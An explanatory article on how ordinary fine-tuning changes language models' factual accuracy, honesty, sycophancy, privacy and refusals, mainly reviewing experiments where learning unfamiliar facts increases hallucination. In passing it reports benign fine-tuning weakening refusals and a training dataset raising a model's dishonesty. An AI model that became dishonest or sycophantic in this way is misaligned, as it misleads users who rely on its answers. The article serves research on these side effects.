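# How ordinary fine-tuning changes a language model's honesty, sycophancy, bias, privacy and calibration

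## What is ordinary fine-tuning, and which properties other than refusal can it change?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. A language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People usually fine-tune one for everyday reasons, such as making a company's general chat model write in the house style or answer customers the way its staff do. Fine-tuning counts as ordinary, or benign, when its purpose is legitimate and the data contains nothing harmful.

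The best-known side effect of ordinary fine-tuning is that the model refuses fewer harmful requests. The same training can also change how often the model invents facts, how readily it agrees with a mistaken user, how it describes groups of people, what personal information it reveals, and how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

### From text predictor to assistant

A chat model starts out as a predictor of text. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025, *Olmo 3*) released the data, code and saved weights ("checkpoints") from every stage of training. In pretraining, the model processes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it from crawled sources and academic PDFs. This training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next token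 better. Two shorter stages follow, one on 100 billion tokens to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and the other on long documents.

The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use because it treats an instruction as text to complete (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). If the prompt is a question about a museum's opening hours, the model may continue with a second question, as in a page of visitor questions.

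Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example conversations and trains the model to reproduce the assistant's responses token by token. Politeness and tone are hard to specify as one correct response, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives as a reason for the next step, preference optimisation. This step uses pairs of responses and trains the model to make the chosen one more likely than the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this through a separate reward model that learns to predict people's preferences, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the pairs. Some developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes successful attempts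 more likely.

The chat version of Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers often leave out the preference stage for reasoning and agent models.

Post-training takes much less time than training the base model. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 took about 56 days from start to evaluation, with roughly 47 spent on the base model and 9 on everything after.

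### What a downstream developer does next

Suppose a retailer has a few thousand archived chats between customers and its support staff, and wants a model to draft replies in the same manner. It starts with a finished chat model and turns each chat into a training example with standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message, and the employee's reply as the target. Then it runs SFT, the same procedure as before, on far less data. To save money, it may use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50.

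For example, the job site Indeed fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain to job seekers why a vacancy might suit them. According to OpenAI, this let Indeed shorten its prompts by 80% and increase its monthly messages from under one million to roughly 20 million.

Fine-tuning is widespread. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and traced large family trees of fine-tuned models. Some developers are closing their fine-tuning services, including Cohere, which deprecated its feature in September 2025. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists its self-serve platform as closing to new organisations in May 2026 and to new jobs from existing customers in January 2027, although models that customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.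 But Thinking Machines released a model with fully open weights in July 2026, along with a service for fine-tuning it, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Ordinary fine-tuning will probably continue, with more of it done on open weights, where no vendor inspects the data or the result.

### Why training on one task changes answers to others

Two facts do most of the explaining: what the training objective contains, and where the model stores what it learns.

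Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective of standard SFT like this, for $m$ examples with system prompt $s_i$, user message $u_i$ and target response $a_i$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the finished chat model and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. The sum (the "loss") falls as the target responses become more probable, and it measures nothing else. In the retailer's case, it doesn't measure whether the model still gives the right capital of France or still answers "I don't know" when it should. Any change to the weights that makes the support replies more probable lowers the loss, whatever its effect on other behavior.

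And it will do something elsewhere, since the network has no separate compartment for customer support. Every prompt runs through the same weights. (LoRA does not escape this: the added matrices act on every prompt too.) Take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on a single training example. To a first approximation, the log-probability of some other answer $y$ to some other prompt $x$ changes by

$$\Delta \log p(y \mid x) \approx \eta \; \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p(a \mid s, u)$$

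The dot product measures how much training on each of the two answers would move the weights in the same direction. If it is positive, training on the support reply also makes the other answer more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The other answer's probability stays the same only if the dot product is zero, and there is no reason to expect exact zeros in a network that reuses its weights for everything.

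Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, divides this influence further into the similarity between the two examples, a normalisation term, and the gap between the model's prediction and the target. A larger gap produces a larger update, and the similarity determines how much that update affects the other example. Training on a support reply that the model would nearly have written anyway therefore has much less effect than training on an unexpected one. Similarity here means how similar the examples are to the network, which may differ from what a person reading the two prompts would call similar.

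In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), a model that learned unfamiliar facts about where things are located then gave more wrong answers to questions about who founded what. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) proposes a reason. When a model cannot work out the right response to a training example, it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of response goes there, and it then gives the same kind of response to other unfamiliar questions. The retailer's archive would be full of such examples. Its staff looked up delivery dates in an order system that the model never sees, so the model can learn to answer with a date but not to give the correct one.

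Sometimes researchers can identify the model components that two behaviours share. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that information about hallucination and information about refusal partly overlap in the same attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Benign fine-tuning that suppresses those heads to improve performance on a task therefore also weakens refusals. Earlier training can also link two behaviours. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), training on documents created such a link, which appeared only when later fine-tuning on one behaviour brought out the other.

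*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) suggests that careful training settings mostly do not prevent these changes. The study fine-tuned whole models on narrow data with traits such as excessive sycophancy. The better a model learned a trait in one domain, the more the trait tended to spread to another. This relation held across model families, sizes and common settings. Regularisation, which limits how far training can change the model, generally reduced the spread only by reducing the learning too. However, those datasets contained undesirable traits, so the result is better evidence of how spillover scales than of how much spillover harmless data causes.

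### The properties at stake

Several of the terms below have looser everyday meanings, and a few of them are easy to run together.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A false statement presented as fact | The support model invents a delivery date. |
| Accuracy | Being right | The model gives the correct return period. |
| Honesty | Saying what one believes | The model reports the answer its internal state supports, even if that answer is wrong. |
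| Abstention | Saying that one does not know or that a question has no answer | "I can't see that order, so I don't know when it will arrive." |
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice | A user insists that 7 × 8 is 54, and the model agrees. |
| Social bias | Systematically different treatment or description of people by group, including reliance on stereotypes | The model writes every nurse as a woman and every surgeon as a man. |
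| Toxicity | Abusive or hateful language | The model answers a complaint with an insult. |
| Memorisation | Storage of training text in a recoverable form | From the first line of an archived chat, the model continues with the customer's real phone number. |
| Contextual privacy | Sharing personal information only where the norms of the situation allow it | An assistant that books a medical appointment leaves the diagnosis out of a note to the user's employer. |
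| Calibration | The match between a model's stated or implied confidence and how often it is right | Of the answers to which the model gives 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. |

Honesty is different from accuracy. A model that has stored a wrong figure for the population of Lagos is honest but inaccurate when it reports that figure. Researchers can also measure the opposite case, in which a model represents the truth but answers otherwise. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to tell true statements from false ones, including negated statements. The probes were almost always right on every model, yet several of the base models answered as if they lacked that information. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. It is also poor evidence of deceit, because the fault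 Laubrock describes lies in how the model turns what it represents into an answer, and "dishonest" may be too strong a word for that.

Memorisation and contextual privacy both concern personal data, but memorisation involves text from the training set. Contextual privacy, as *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) uses the idea, is about whether it is appropriate for a model to mention information at a given moment, when it has access to that information for a good reason. Examples include a user's emails and the model's notes from earlier conversations. A model can violate contextual privacy without having memorised anything.

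### Why refusal scores cannot stand in for the rest

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models with one pass over Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions and responses, then tested them on 330 harmful requests. The share of responses given the worst harmfulness rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

After a result like that, a developer might run a refusal test on any fine-tuned model, but this only measures whether the model turns down harmful requests. The test need not include a mistaken user, a question without an answer or information to keep private, so a model could refuse every request in it and still invent delivery dates.

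In experiments, fine-tuning has made models less accurate and worse at protecting privacy, with little change in how they handle harmful requests. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, fine-tuned five chat models to write in a warmer style. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, but their probability of a wrong answer on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning on real support dialogues cut a contextual-privacy score by 17 to 19 percent, in relative terms, while results on a test of harmful agent tasks changed by at most 2 percent.

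Refusal and factual accuracy can even move in opposite directions. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, reducing hallucination weakened refusals. A developer who used the refusal score as a proxy for the model's other properties would have concluded that the model was getting worse overall, when its factual accuracy had improved.

### Three comparisons that readers confuse

Studies of the effects of fine-tuning compare quite different pairs of models, and much confusion comes from applying results from one pair to another.

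Some studies compare a base model with the chat model made from it. The difference between them reflects all of the developer's post-training, including any training intended to make the model truthful or polite. Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that the direction of the effect depended on the question. On average, post-training worsened the models' answers about whether a German text came from a person or an AI, but it fixed the answers of the base models that had done poorly on negated statements.

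Other studies compare one training stage with the next, which helps to show when a change occurred. In the two models for which Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage, the drop on the authorship question occurred during SFT. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, report that an ordinary-looking dataset of business skills raised dishonesty in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This is good evidence that innocuous data can have such an effect. But the data was part of Anthropic's own post-training, so the case does not show what happens when a customer fine-tunes the finished product.

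The only direct test of ordinary downstream fine-tuning is to compare a finished chat model with its fine-tuned copy. The chat model has already been trained to be polite and cautious, and the test shows how much of that training survives fine-tuning on a small dataset, such as a retailer's few thousand chats. Ibrahim and colleagues made this comparison and added a control fine-tune, which is a model trained in the same way on data that lacks only the feature under study. They rewrote the same conversations in a cold style instead of a warm one and trained two of the models on them. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the warm models' errors, rather than further training as such.

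The term "base model" adds to the confusion. OpenAI's guide uses it for whatever model the customer starts from, and Goel and colleagues use it for models such as gpt-4o-mini, a finished chat model, before training them further. "Original model" is a safer name for the starting checkpoint, which leaves "base model" for a model after pretraining only.

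## Does teaching a model new facts make it answer wrongly about old ones?

In 2023 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a talk that training on correct answers can teach a model to make things up. According to The Decoder, Schulman described a model's knowledge as a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers out of it. Suppose the training data gives "Sci-Fi" as the genre of Star Wars. If that fact is already in the graph, the model only learns to retrieve it. But if the data asks for the title of the Han Solo spin-off and the film is not in the graph, training still makes "Solo" more probable, and the habit of producing a plausible title may carry over to other questions.

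Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already put the argument more generally. Take the retailer's delivery dates again, which the staff read off a screen that the model can't see. Write $h$ for what is on the screen and $x$ for the reply. The best the model can do is to match the replies on average:

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Drawing a reply from this distribution amounts to guessing $h$ and then writing as confidently as if the guess were a fact.

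Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, described two possible results of fine-tuning a model on a fact it lacks. The model may memorise that one question and answer, which Goldberg thought harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise and learn to answer questions without knowing the answers. A reader objected in a comment on the post that in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, supervised fine-tuned models hallucinated less than their base models. This is a fair objection to any claim that supervised fine-tuning makes models less truthful overall, but the unfamiliar facts could still do harm that the rest of the training outweighs. Testing that required an experiment that varied only the unfamiliar facts.

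### The founding experiment

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), did this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset built from facts of the form (subject, relation, object). For example, the fact that Paris is in France becomes the question "Where is Paris located?" with the answer "France". The model answered without documents to consult (a "closed-book" test), and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

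The training questions covered 12 relations, including birthplaces, spouses, record labels and capitals. Each training set had 6,142 questions, and the researchers varied the share whose answers the model didn't know. They also removed any training example that shared a subject or an answer with the test set, so that no training example could directly supply a test answer.

The hard part is deciding what a model knows. Gekhman and colleagues built a procedure for this called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which handles each question as follows:

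1. Write ten prompts, each of which puts four randomly chosen solved questions of the same kind before the real one. A base model needs such examples to see what sort of answer to give.
2. For each prompt, take the "greedy" answer, which comes from choosing the most probable token at every step. This gives 10 answers.
3. For each prompt, also sample 16 answers at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that sometimes lets less probable tokens through. This gives another 160.
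4. Work out the fraction of correct answers among the greedy ones and among the sampled ones, and assign the question to one of four categories.

| Category | Rule | Example | What the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answers are always right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Ernest Holmes every time |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answers are sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Belmopan under some prompts, Punta Gorda under others |
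| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answers are never right, but some sampled ones are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

Of the questions in the dataset, 24% were HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. The Unknown label is reliable, since even after fine-tuning, no model answered more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions correctly. The WeaklyKnown label is less reliable, because a model that samples common occupations may well guess "journalist" by luck in 160 tries.

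### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

When half the training examples were known to the model and half were unknown, the model fitted most of the known ones quickly but took far longer to fit the unknown ones. Accuracy on a separate development set peaked early, when the model had fitted most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. Across the different training sets, this peak came after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the data). By 50 epochs, the model had fitted all the examples, and its accuracy on new questions had dropped.

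In a training set of fixed size, more unknown examples means fewer known ones, so Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the lack of known examples explained the harm. They deleted the unknown examples and trained again on what was left. When they stopped training at peak accuracy, the deletion made almost no difference, so the unknown examples had been close to neutral until then. After 50 epochs, the models trained with unknown examples were clearly worse than the filtered ones, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples. The filtered models lost very little from the long training, so long training alone can't explain the decline.

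The damage is clearest in models trained on a single category. Each cell below shows accuracy at the early stopping point before the arrow and at 50 epochs after it.

| Training data | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
| Only MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| Only WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
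| Only Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

The HighlyKnown questions are ones that PaLM 2-S got right under all ten prompts before fine-tuning. After 50 epochs of training on Unknown facts alone, it got nearly half of them wrong.

This result fits poorly with Goldberg's claim that memorising an unfamiliar answer is the harmless outcome, because the harm appeared just as the model memorised such answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the model had picked up a habit of guessing or had damaged its stored facts.

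### The regression, with numbers

Gekhman and colleagues also measured how much each kind of example mattered. After every epoch they noted the test accuracy and the number of known and unknown examples the model had fitted so far. Then they fitted a linear equation to all of these measurements, where $|D|$ is the size of the training set:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

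If a training set is half known and half unknown, the equation predicts 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4% accuracy for a model that has fitted all of it, and 36.9 + 3.65 = 40.55% for a model that has fitted only the known half. Learning the unknown half therefore lowers predicted accuracy by 4.15 percentage points, slightly more than the 3.65 points gained from the known half.

The half-and-half model actually scored 43.0% at the early stopping point, when it had fitted most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and 38.8% at the end. The equation predicts the gap between these scores almost exactly, though both of its predictions are about 2.4 points too low. It is less accurate at the extreme, where the model has fully fitted a set of only unknown facts. It predicts 28.6% there, and the measured score was 25.8%.

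The researchers ran the same analysis on seven relations that never appeared in training, such as who owns a company or who wrote a book. Here the starting value was 36.2, the known coefficient +3.2 and the unknown coefficient −3.0. Learning the unknown half of the same training set would lower the score on these questions by 1.5 points. Learning unknown facts therefore also lowers scores on unrelated questions, but by less than on the kinds of question in the training data.

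### What to keep and what to filter out

Stopping training early and removing the unknown facts beforehand both worked as remedies in this setting. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3, Meta's open model family, also took care to keep their instruction data in line with what the model had already learned.

However, training only on the facts a model knows best can lower its accuracy. The model trained on MaybeKnown facts did better overall than the one trained on HighlyKnown facts (43.6% against 40.5%). Nearly all of the gain came from questions the model half knew, where accuracy was almost ten points higher, while accuracy on HighlyKnown questions barely fell. Examples that the model answers correctly only under some prompts seem to teach it to retrieve facts it can't reliably recall. With early stopping, the natural mixture did just as well, so a developer who monitors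 accuracy on suitable questions may not need to filter.

### How far test accuracy can stand in for hallucination

The experiment measured accuracy, and a fall in accuracy is not always a rise in hallucination. Gekhman and colleagues argue that accuracy can stand in for hallucination here. Training supplies none of the answers to the test questions that the original model could not answer, so every fine-tuned model will fail on those. Any difference in accuracy between two fine-tuned models must then come mostly from questions the original model could answer, and a wrong answer to one of these is a hallucination in the sense used here.

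The argument is sound for HighlyKnown questions, but I would make it more cautiously for the middle categories, where the original model was often wrong.

The model may also give the same wrong answer either because it has lost the fact or because it still holds the fact but fails to produce it, and the study counts both cases.

The experimental setting also limits the findings. Gekhman and colleagues used a single base model, whereas most customers start from a finished chat model. The answers were only a few words long. The 50 epochs of training were far more than most people would run on purpose, although a later replication showed that the number of epochs does not reliably indicate whether fine-tuning is safe.

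### Replication on open models

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, ran a simplified version of the experiment on Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They used only the two extreme categories, training on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and testing on other HighlyKnown facts of the same kinds. As a control, they also fine-tuned the models without the Unknown facts.

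The smallest model learned the question format within one or two epochs and reached 93% on the test facts. Then it began to absorb the new facts, and its score fell by about 15 points, to 78%. The control stayed stable and finished at 96%. The two larger models lost 11 to 12 points, while their controls held steady at 95 to 97%. The decline began much sooner than it had with PaLM 2-S, but the learning rate was also five times as high, so a figure like "only three epochs" is hard to interpret without the other settings.

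Accuracy fell more on facts that the models knew less firmly. On MaybeKnown questions, the larger models dropped 18 to 19 points. Training only on known facts, as in the control, gave better results with one exception. The smallest model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions fell from around 16% to under 5% in the control but hardly changed with the mixed data. This fits the earlier finding that training only on HighlyKnown facts does little for knowledge that is hard to retrieve.

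How the unknown facts are distributed may matter as well as their number. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment with four types of knowledge. The researchers replaced 5% to 100% of one type with unknown facts and kept the other three fully known. Performance fell gradually at first, then sharply once unknown facts made up most of that type. A small type that was entirely unknown reduced performance more than types that mixed known and unknown facts. For the retailer, a product range that the model has never encountered could be riskier than the overall share of unknown facts suggests.

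Despite this damage, the model may not gain much usable knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues' smallest model answered about 95% of the new questions it had trained on, but repeating a trained answer is an easy test. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned on a specialist domain reached up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training data, but recalled none of the new entities with uncommon names.

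### A more ordinary dataset

Few people fine-tune on 8,000 obscure facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, the set of harmless instructions mentioned earlier. They used another model to pick out the examples that contained factual knowledge and turn them into short questions. They held some of these back and tested Qwen on the ones whose answers it had firmly known at the start.

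Accuracy began at 82.1%, rose to 86.9% after three epochs, and fell to 79.5% after five. The overall loss of 2.6 points is only six of the test's 229 questions, which is weak evidence of a decline. The 7.4-point fall from the peak is about 17 questions and seems to be stronger evidence, but measuring from the highest of several noisy scores always makes the later drop look bigger. There was also no run without the unfamiliar facts, so the Alpaca result can't show that they caused the decline.

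Early stopping may not protect old facts if the stopping point is chosen by something other than factual accuracy. Kaplan and colleagues chose theirs by how often a judge preferred the model's responses. This led them to the fourth epoch, when factual accuracy had already dropped to 80.3%. Stopping protected the facts for Gekhman and colleagues because they chose the point by accuracy on factual questions. A developer who watches only the quality of the support replies could easily train past the point where the model's other knowledge starts to suffer.

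### Long answers

A paragraph-long answer can mix true and false claims, and one training example can contain both familiar and unfamiliar facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) therefore assessed each claim separately in *Stick to What You Know*. They took 3,468 examples from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and split the responses into single claims. A second model wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the base version of Qwen 3 4B answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if the model gave a supporting answer to at least two of the questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. About 79% of the factual claims passed, so roughly a fifth were new to the model, even though the dataset was fairly ordinary.

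They then built three training sets with the same prompts and the same numbers of answers and refusals, but different shares of known claims. Each trained model wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automatic checker compared the biographies with Wikipedia.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
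| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

The model trained only on known claims was the most accurate, as expected from the short-answer experiments. But it declined to write 214 of the biographies and produced fewer true statements in total. Since refusals tend to involve obscure people, the biographies it did write were probably easier. The model trained on half unknown claims was as inaccurate as the one trained entirely on unknown claims, although a linear rule would put its accuracy in the middle. The pattern was the same on a second test, which used descriptions of 500 varied entities (84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0%). The three training sets differed somewhat in the number of claims per response, which the researchers could not hold constant.

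*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested three finished chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters. It compared training on correct reference text from Wikipedia with training on text the model had written itself, after a checker had removed claims the references did not support. Both kinds of text were largely accurate, but the model's own text was more likely to contain facts the model had already learned. Answers were 4 to 33 percentage points more accurate after training on the model's own text than after training on the reference text, for all three models and all three topics (biographies, plots and medical terms). Even with its errors left in, the model's own text led to more accurate answers than the reference text in six of the nine cases.

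Training on reference text sometimes made a model more accurate than it had been before. It raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B-Instruct's biographies from 29.6% to 54.9%, partly because the answers became much shorter and the model declined more often. Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on plots fell from 47.4% to 25.8%, although its answers also became shorter. The comparison is harder to interpret because the models trained for ten times as many steps on the reference text, and unfamiliar facts harmed PaLM 2-S most when training was long.

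Apart from PaLM 2-S, whose size Google has not published, the models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters. A larger model will already have learned more of the facts in a public dataset, so fewer of them should be new to it. This doesn't help the retailer much, because its order numbers and delivery dates are new to a model of any size.

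## Why does learning new facts disturb old ones, and can it be avoided?

There are three main explanations, and they lead to different predictions about which new facts do harm.

The simplest explanation, which Schulman argued for, is that the model learns a habit of guessing. Training on answers that the model can't know rewards guessing, and the model may then guess even when it could have recalled the answer. If this is right, unfamiliar facts should do about equal harm regardless of topic.

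The model may instead run out of storage, since it has a fixed number of weights and new facts could displace old ones. If so, the harm should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind.

The remaining explanation is interference. A network represents similar things in similar ways, so an update that teaches it about one town may also change its answers about other towns. If this is right, new facts should mostly damage the old facts they resemble, and new facts that resemble none of the old ones should do almost no damage.

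### A million invented places

Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions by teaching the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, which the researchers made by cutting real place names into tokens and recombining them (Bergamo and Pasadena gave "Bergadena"). Others had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The researchers assigned each place a real country at random and always worded the question the same way.

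The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to a million, and the model learned all of them every time. With a million name-like places, its accuracy on old facts fell by 39 percentage points from its peak. With identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points, however many there were. Changing the answers from real countries to invented country names or random labels made little difference. At a million facts, accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and 4 points with identifiers.

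They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each name-like name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of these names and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Then they trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

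| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Loss on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 pp |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 pp |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 pp |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 pp |

The loss rises with similarity at every step. The similarity existed before fine-tuning, so it can't be a by-product of the damage.

A shortage of storage is an unlikely cause here, because identifiers need storage too and learning a million of them did the model very little harm. A rough calculation supports this. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual capacity of such models as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which is at least 3 billion bits for this one. Picking one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so a million answers need less than 0.3% of that capacity.

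Limited storage can still cause forgetting in a model that is nearly full. Marek and colleagues trained a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. It could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with a penalty meant to prevent this. A model with far less pretraining for its size did not have that trade-off.

A learned habit of guessing is harder to rule out as the cause of the harm. A general habit would have done equal harm with both kinds of name, since the model was trained on the same number of unfamiliar questions with each. But the model may have learned a narrower habit of guessing a country for anything that looks like a place name, while treating strings that begin with "Loc_" as a separate case. That would also harm answers about real places, and more so the more closely the new names resembled real ones. The experiment is therefore good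 evidence that the harm depends on similarity, but weaker evidence that similar names disturb stored facts.

### How learning about Bergadena affects Milan

To explain why similarity matters, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's factual knowledge as an associative memory, a store that pairs each subject with its answer. Inside the network, a vector $k_{\text{Milan}}$ (the "key") represents Milan, and another vector $u_{\text{Italy}}$ represents the answer "Italy". The store is a sum of answer-key products, one for each fact:

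$$W = u_{\text{Italy}}\,k_{\text{Milan}}^{\top} + u_{\text{Japan}}\,k_{\text{Kyoto}}^{\top} + \dots$$

To answer a question about a place $x$, the model gives each country $y$ the score $s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$ and picks the country with the highest score. If all keys have length 1, the Milan key's overlap with itself is 1, so for a question about Milan the Milan product counts in full and gives Italy a high score. The Kyoto product counts only in proportion to the overlap $k_{\text{Kyoto}}\cdot k_{\text{Milan}}$, so it adds a little noise unless the two keys are at right angles.

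Now train the model on a new fact, that Bergadena is in Greece. The loss is $-\log p(\text{Greece})$. Its gradient with respect to each country's score is the probability $p_y$ that the model gives that country, minus 1 in the case of Greece. One step of size $\eta$ against this gradient therefore changes the store by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^{\top}$$

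where $\bar{u}$ is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. This is one more answer-key product, so the new fact enters the store in the same form as the old ones.

The same update changes the score of Greece when somebody asks about Milan:

$$\Delta s_{\text{Greece}}(\text{Milan}) = \eta\;\big[u_{\text{Greece}}\cdot(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar{u})\big]\;\big[k_{\text{Bergadena}}\cdot k_{\text{Milan}}\big]$$

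The first bracket is the size of the push towards Greece, which does not depend on Milan. The second is the overlap between the keys for Milan and Bergadena. With an overlap of 0.7, Milan receives 70% of the push that Bergadena receives, and with an overlap of zero it receives none. The model stops placing Milan in Italy once Greece, or any other country, scores higher than Italy.

With many new facts, the pushes go towards different countries and partly cancel. The remaining disturbance grows roughly with $\eta\sqrt{S/d}$, where $S$ is the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. An old fact survives if its answer's lead over the runner-up is larger than this disturbance. Facts with a small lead should therefore be lost first, which fits the larger losses on half-known facts in the replication described earlier.

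The derivation is greatly simplified. It treats each update as a single small step and puts every fact in one store, although an extension to several layers keeps the same ordering. It assumes that each new fact has an answer no other fact uses, but in the experiment a million places shared the world's countries as answers. It also holds the keys fixed, but they moved during training. After training on 10,000 name-like places, the representations of old names had drifted by about 11% (measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity to their original position). With identifiers, the drift stopped at about 5%.

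Taken literally, the formula also gets one comparison wrong. A million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 give $S \approx 200{,}000$, while 10,000 name-like places with a similarity of 0.71 give only about 5,000. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the name-like places. Perhaps the measured similarities include a component that nearly all inputs share and that matters little for recall. The account correctly ranks the four kinds of name when the number of facts is fixed, but it can't yet predict the amount of forgetting from similarity.

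### When a whole type of fact is new

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* tests interference in a harder setting, using a dataset called *Biography-Reasoning*. The dataset contains 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. The researchers first taught the Qwen model about 2,000 of these people through repeated biographies. They used half of them as known facts for fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 people supplied the unknown facts.

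Then they fine-tuned the model on questions about all four types of fact, replacing one type at a time with unknown facts. Accuracy on that type always fell by more than half, for example from 54.9% to 25.2% for birth years. Accuracy on the other three types never fell by more than about three points. Accuracy on real-world questions fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%, depending on which type was unknown.

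This dataset is also the source of the earlier finding that even a few unknown facts do a lot of harm when the training data contains no familiar facts of the same type.

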